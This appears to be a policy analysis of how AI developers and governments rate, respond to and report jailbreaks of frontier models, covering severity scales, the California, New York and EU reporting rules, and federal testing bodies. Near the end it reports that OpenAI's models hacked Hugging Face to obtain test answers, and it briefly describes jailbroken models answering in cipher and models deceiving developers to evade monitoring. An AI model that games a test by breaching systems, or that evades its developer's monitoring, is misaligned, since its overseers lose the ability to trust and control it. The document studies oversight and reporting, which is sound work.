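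Breadth is the axis that fits biology worst. In hacking, a jailbreak that works on many tasks lets an attacker try many targets, so it makes sense to give it extra points. In biology, one complete route to one dangerous pathogen could be enough for a catastrophe. A narrow jailbreak that revealed that route would score lower on breadth and, if the finder kept it secret, on discoverability too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that limited jailbreaks in high-risk fields can still be dangerous. A rater could raise the level under Anthropic's rule, but a scale for biology shouldn't depend on an exception for its most serious cases.

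Biology probably needs its own severity levels, with more weight on whether the model gets an attacker past a step that would otherwise stop them. The Forum already considers model capabilities in the two fields separately. Its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) focuses on whether AI lowers the barriers to creating known or new biological threats. 0DIN uses the same formula to score jailbreaks involving anthrax and jailbreaks involving Harry Potter, which makes its scores easy to compare but hard to interpret as a measure of danger.

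### What each level triggers

A rating helps a safety team only if it changes what the team does. Anthropic has tied a specific response only to the most severe class of jailbreak, for which it promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations immediately after confirming the severity. It also said in June that it was creating a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

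| Level | Response Anthropic has promised |
|---|---|
| Critical (CJS-4) | Preliminary mitigations begin immediately after the company confirms the severity |
| High, medium or low (CJS-3 to CJS-1) | No deadline or specific action for the level |
| None or informational (CJS-0) | No deadline or specific action for the level |

The promise is weaker than "immediate" suggests because it applies only after Anthropic confirms the severity, and the company has set no limit on how long that may take. Round-the-clock monitoring should mean that someone sees a report quickly, but comparing a jailbreak with other models and trying it on many tasks could take days. A preliminary mitigation may also block only the reported prompt, which is much easier than blocking its variants.

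Anthropic's example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banking systems, but none of the four axes measures whether anyone is using a jailbreak. A public prompt that works across many offensive tasks is CJS-4 even if nobody has used it in an attack. A narrow, difficult jailbreak might get a low total even if a criminal group used it every day. Raters could use their judgement to raise the second jailbreak's rating, but active misuse isn't among the three reasons Anthropic lists for doing so.

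CISA's change of policy suggests that it would be better to treat severity as one of several factors that determine the deadline. A developer could also consider whether anyone is using the jailbreak, whether the technique is public and whether it works on other companies' models. It might then have to block a medium-severity jailbreak within hours if people were using it, but could leave a high-severity one that only a government institute knew about until it had properly retrained its classifier. Two developers with the same severity scale could still choose different deadlines, but outsiders could see the difference.

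Resilient Cyber would also consider how a company has deployed the model. The same jailbreak technique poses very different risks in a customer-service chatbot and in an agent that controls a company's servers. This is a good reason for businesses to make their own assessments, especially of attacks that hijack an agent. Deployment matters less when the user is the attacker, because the damage then happens on somebody else's systems.

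CNAS lists more possible responses than Anthropic does, but doesn't assign them to fixed levels. They include blocking the particular jailbreak, correcting the safeguards more thoroughly, allowing access only to people who have proved their identity, and cutting off public access. The government can also help likely victims strengthen their defences, which might be the most useful response to a jailbreak that nobody can block quickly.

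Anthropic's promise to tell the government about "significant" jailbreaks isn't tied to a severity level either. If it had promised to report every jailbreak rated CJS-2 or higher, officials would know what to expect and could ask for the scores behind a rating. Amazon's finding would still have fallen below CJS-2 by Anthropic's assessment, so officials would also need a way to challenge a rating of zero.

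## Government intake and legal duties to report

The US government learned of the Fable 5 jailbreak in June 2026 because Amazon's chief executive chose to mention it. Anthropic has since voluntarily promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks. California, New York and the European Union require developers to report some AI incidents, but their rules mostly cover harm that has already happened. A developer that learns of a dangerous jailbreak therefore usually doesn't have to report it until somebody uses it.

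California's SB 53 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025) has been in force since January 2026. The final text of New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, is the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. The governor signed it in March, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In Europe, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a code of practice sets out the details.

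| | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after concluding, or having good reason to believe, that one has occurred | 2 to 15 days after learning that the model was involved, depending on the harm |
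| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | No separate deadline |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records law; officials may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, state agencies and the federal government | Exempt from public-records law; officials may pass reports to other government bodies | Confidential under the AI Act, which allows sharing with non-EU countries that sign confidentiality agreements |

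### What counts as an incident in California and New York

Both states use the same definition of a "critical safety incident". It applies only to frontier models, meaning those whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it has four categories:

- **Weights.** Someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- **Catastrophe.** Harm results from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised.
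- **Loss of control.** The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- **Deception.** A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour do not count.

The deception category does not clearly cover jailbreaks, because in a jailbreak a person deceives the model. When a customer tricks the bookshop's chatbot into naming the murderer, the chatbot has not deceived the shop. A lawyer could argue that a jailbroken model that answers in cipher is hiding its output from the developer, but it does so because the user told it to.

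A jailbreak is more likely to fall under the catastrophe category, which is narrow. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user.

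The definition excludes information that people could already get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. This test of uplift is stricter for developers than Anthropic's severity scale, which also counts what weaker AI models can do. A company could not claim this exclusion just by showing that a rival's chatbot would have given the same answer.

Lawmakers in New York and California had considered broader wording. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act also covered the critical failure of technical controls and the unauthorised use of a frontier model, according to the National Law Review. Either phrase could plausibly have covered a universal jailbreak. In California, amendments limited some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The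 penalty applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any of them.

### The European code

The EU's code of practice covers much smaller harms. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the AI Act. A company can comply another way, but it can't opt out of the Act, which the European Commission has had the power to enforce since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, listed Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories. The code therefore applies to xAI, now SpaceXAI, which is not a member of the Frontier Model Forum.

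In the English text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the deadline for a first report depends on the harm:

- **Two days** for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- **Five days** for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights.
- **Ten days** for a death.
- **Fifteen days** for serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or for a breach of fundamental rights.

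The company must report an incident even if the model was only indirectly involved, or if the company only has good reason to suspect a connection. The first report doesn't have to explain the jailbreak, but later reports must analyze the cause, including the inputs used and any way someone got around the safeguards. These later reports are due at least every four weeks until the company has resolved the incident.

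The code also defines a "near miss", a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons that a researcher finds before attackers do seems to qualify. Near misses have no reporting deadline of their own, but they can require a company to update its Model Report. Each signatory gives the AI Office this report, which explains why the model's risks are acceptable and what conditions would invalidate that explanation. If a near miss or other development materially undermines the explanation, the company has to update the report within "a reasonable amount of time" and normally give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it.

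Of these rules, this one comes closest to requiring a developer to tell a government about a jailbreak that has hurt nobody. But the developer decides whether the jailbreak has undermined its case, so it has about as much discretion as Anthropic kept when it promised to report "significant" jailbreaks.

### Applying the rules to three situations

Suppose a researcher finds a universal jailbreak and tells the developer. Later, criminals use the same jailbreak in an attack, and eventually people die.

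| Situation | California and New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher finds the jailbreak; no harm | No duty to report | No incident report, but possibly an updated Model Report |
| Criminals use it in a cyberattack | Probably no duty if people direct the attack | Report within five days if the breach is serious, or two if it seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure |
| It contributes to deaths | A duty if a CBRN weapon kills or seriously injures more than 50 people; doubtful for smaller attacks | Report within ten days, even for one death |

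The state laws cover a cyberattack only if the model acted without meaningful human supervision. In the GTG-1002 espionage case, Claude did most of the tactical work, but people chose the targets and supervised. A gang that directs a jailbroken model could therefore cause more than $1 billion of damage without the developer having a clear duty to report it.

The rules on deaths have similar gaps. If a jailbroken model helped someone make a chemical weapon that killed ten people, the developer could argue that no catastrophe had materialised because fewer than 50 people died. A regulator could reply that the weapon might have killed hundreds and that the risk materialised when the attacker used it. Arnold and Llerena, of the Institute for Law & AI, take the stricter view of the definition in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). A conventional bomb isn't a CBRN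 weapon, so help building one would probably fall outside the definition however many people the bomb killed.

The 24-hour deadline doesn't fill these gaps, because it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. Neither state's incident law clearly requires a developer to call the police if it sees a user extracting instructions for a nerve agent, though the developer might well do so.

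All these duties fall on developers. A researcher who finds a jailbreak has no duty to report it, and neither does another company that learns of it. Members of the public can use the California and New York reporting channels, but only for critical safety incidents, and officials don't have to review the public's reports.

### A serious incident that may not have been reportable

In July 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face to obtain the answers to a test. This was not a jailbreak, but it shows how much the state definition can miss. Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the breach under the laws of California, New York or Illinois, which has adopted the same definition.

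Nobody died or was injured, and the financial damage was limited, so only the deception category could apply. The models may have deceived OpenAI, or they may have used every available means to solve the task without hiding anything. The exception for tests designed to provoke deception arguably didn't apply, because this test was designed to measure hacking skills. The hardest point to establish would have been that the breach showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

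Arnold and Llerena object that a company often has to investigate an incident before it can tell whether these conditions hold, even though reporting is meant to uncover such facts. A company would face the same problem with a jailbreak like Amazon's, because the first results did not show the full extent of what the technique could do. Even a mandatory report would have given officials little information, since California and New York require only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved internal use.

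### Indirect duties and possible changes

The state laws also bar developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or how they manage them, and this rule could bring a jailbreak to light. A company could be in breach if it publicly called its safeguards unbroken while it knew of a universal jailbreak for biological weapons, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

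SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks if they tell federal authorities or California's Attorney General about a specific and substantial danger to the public. Lawmakers removed contractors from this protection, so it does not cover an outside tester who has signed a bounty's non-disclosure agreement, even though that tester may know the most about the jailbreak.

New York could extend its rules most easily. The office that receives reports can adopt regulations and consider additional reporting requirements, which might include serious jailbreaks that have caused no harm. The power is broadly worded, but a company could argue that it doesn't let the office add a category that the legislature had dropped. SB 53 gives California's emergency office no similar power. Each year, California will review only the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers.

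Congress has not passed an equivalent law. In June 2026 the law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan discussion draft that would create a federal framework for AI and temporarily override certain state laws. If Congress overrode the reporting duties without replacing them, developers would be required to report even less than they are now. Both states allow their officials to accept compliance with federal rules instead, if those rules are at least as strict, though New York would still want copies of the reports.

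### The government testing institutes

Because the legal duties are narrow, governments depend mainly on voluntary arrangements to learn about jailbreaks. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute test models with the developers' cooperation, often before release. They usually find jailbreaks themselves, so they don't have to wait for a company to decide that one is significant. They tell the developer, which decides what to fix, and can test the fix afterwards.

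This has worked well with OpenAI and Anthropic, but the institutes know most about the companies that give them access, and their testers can't try every technique that the public will. Neither institute regulates AI companies, which probably makes developers more willing to cooperate. However, CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which imposed the export controls on Fable 5.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up another voluntary arrangement, under which developers can give the government access to their most cyber-capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The NSA decides which models qualify, using classified tests of what they can do. The order expressly rules out using this arrangement to create a mandatory licence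 for new models. It does not mention testing safeguards, so Anthropic's June commitment to let officials test its safeguards before release goes further.

### The federal clearinghouse

The same order created a clearinghouse for cybersecurity flaws, called GOLD EAGLE. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives 2 July as the deadline for setting it up, and K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) dates its announcement to 14 July. The Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of War run it with companies that take part voluntarily.

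The clearinghouse does not appear to handle jailbreaks. The order directs it to coordinate searches for software vulnerabilities, confirm the ones found, decide which to fix first and distribute patches. The White House (2026) wrote in its launch announcement that the clearinghouse had already begun taking in vulnerabilities from across industries, but did not mention jailbreaks. CERT/CC has called a jailbreak a software vulnerability, but a system built to distribute patches would have little to send out for a hosted model, because its customers have nothing to install.

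The clearinghouse could still help with the consequences of a jailbreak. If a jailbroken model found an unknown flaw in banking software, GOLD EAGLE could help the banks repair it while the developer dealt with the jailbreak itself. It would have had little to do in the Amazon case, since Moussouris described no newly discovered flaws.

Even the clearinghouse's main task may be too ambitious. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts considered the government's promises overblown, though they thought the clearinghouse could help organisations decide what to patch first. Adding jailbreaks to its work would require staff who can test language models, and CAISI already has such staff.

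### CNAS's proposed process

CNAS proposed in June that CAISI and the NSA handle jailbreaks together. They would meet model developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders currently had the advantage. This would help officials put alarming reports in context. For example, if most leading models had recently become easier to break, a new jailbreak in one of them would be weak evidence that its developer's safeguards were worse than others'.

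The two agencies would also run a permanent process for handling individual jailbreaks. They would receive each report, reproduce the jailbreak and its variants, and try it on models from across the industry. They would then rate its severity on CNAS's four axes, inform other parts of the government and authorise publication in a way that limited the danger. The response would depend on the rating.

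In June 2026, such a process would have given Amazon an obvious place to send its paper, and government testers could have made the comparison with weaker models that Anthropic had to make itself. Officials would also have had a written assessment before they decided on export controls. They might still have imposed the controls, since CNAS acknowledges that the process would inform the government's decisions but not determine them.

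The CNAS proposal sets no deadlines, does not require developers to submit jailbreaks, and does not specify what would happen if a researcher published one without authorisation. It also does not guarantee developers access to the evidence against them, which was Anthropic's main complaint. There is no public sign that the two agencies have adopted the process.

### Whether reporting invites punishment

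After the suspension of Fable 5, a developer might reasonably hesitate to use such a process. Under CNAS's plan, a company would give evidence of its own failures to the NSA, which had reportedly wanted export controls before the model's release, and to part of the department that imposed the controls.

The Frontier Model Forum worries that reporting duties will discourage voluntary sharing. At a government workshop in May, it also warned against deadlines too short for a thorough analysis. New York's 72-hour deadline may be too short, although a developer can amend its report later.

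But keeping quiet would not have protected Anthropic in June, because Amazon told the government. If a developer stays silent, officials may hear about a jailbreak from someone else, without the developer's tests or a proposed fix.

The state laws punish a company for failing to report an incident, not for having one. But neither law stops officials from using a report as evidence that the company broke its own safety rules, and California can forward reports to the federal government. The European Commission has stated that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm network act legal, says it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice.

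Companies' fear of being punished for what they report is a better reason to protect those that report than to keep reporting voluntary. Arnold and Llerena point out that when reporting is voluntary, companies that disclose incidents attract more scrutiny than those that say nothing. A duty on every large developer would remove much of that disadvantage. The law could require a brief confidential notice within days and a full analysis later, and it could bar officials from penalising a company merely for what it had promptly reported. Officials would still need the power to act if a jailbreak were dangerous and the company refused to fix it.

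A legal duty to report jailbreaks would need a high threshold. FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 alone, and a separate report on each would overwhelm a small government office. A workable rule might require one report for each new technique that reliably gets expert-level help from a model with a CBRN weapon or a major cyberattack. Minor findings could go into a regular summary.
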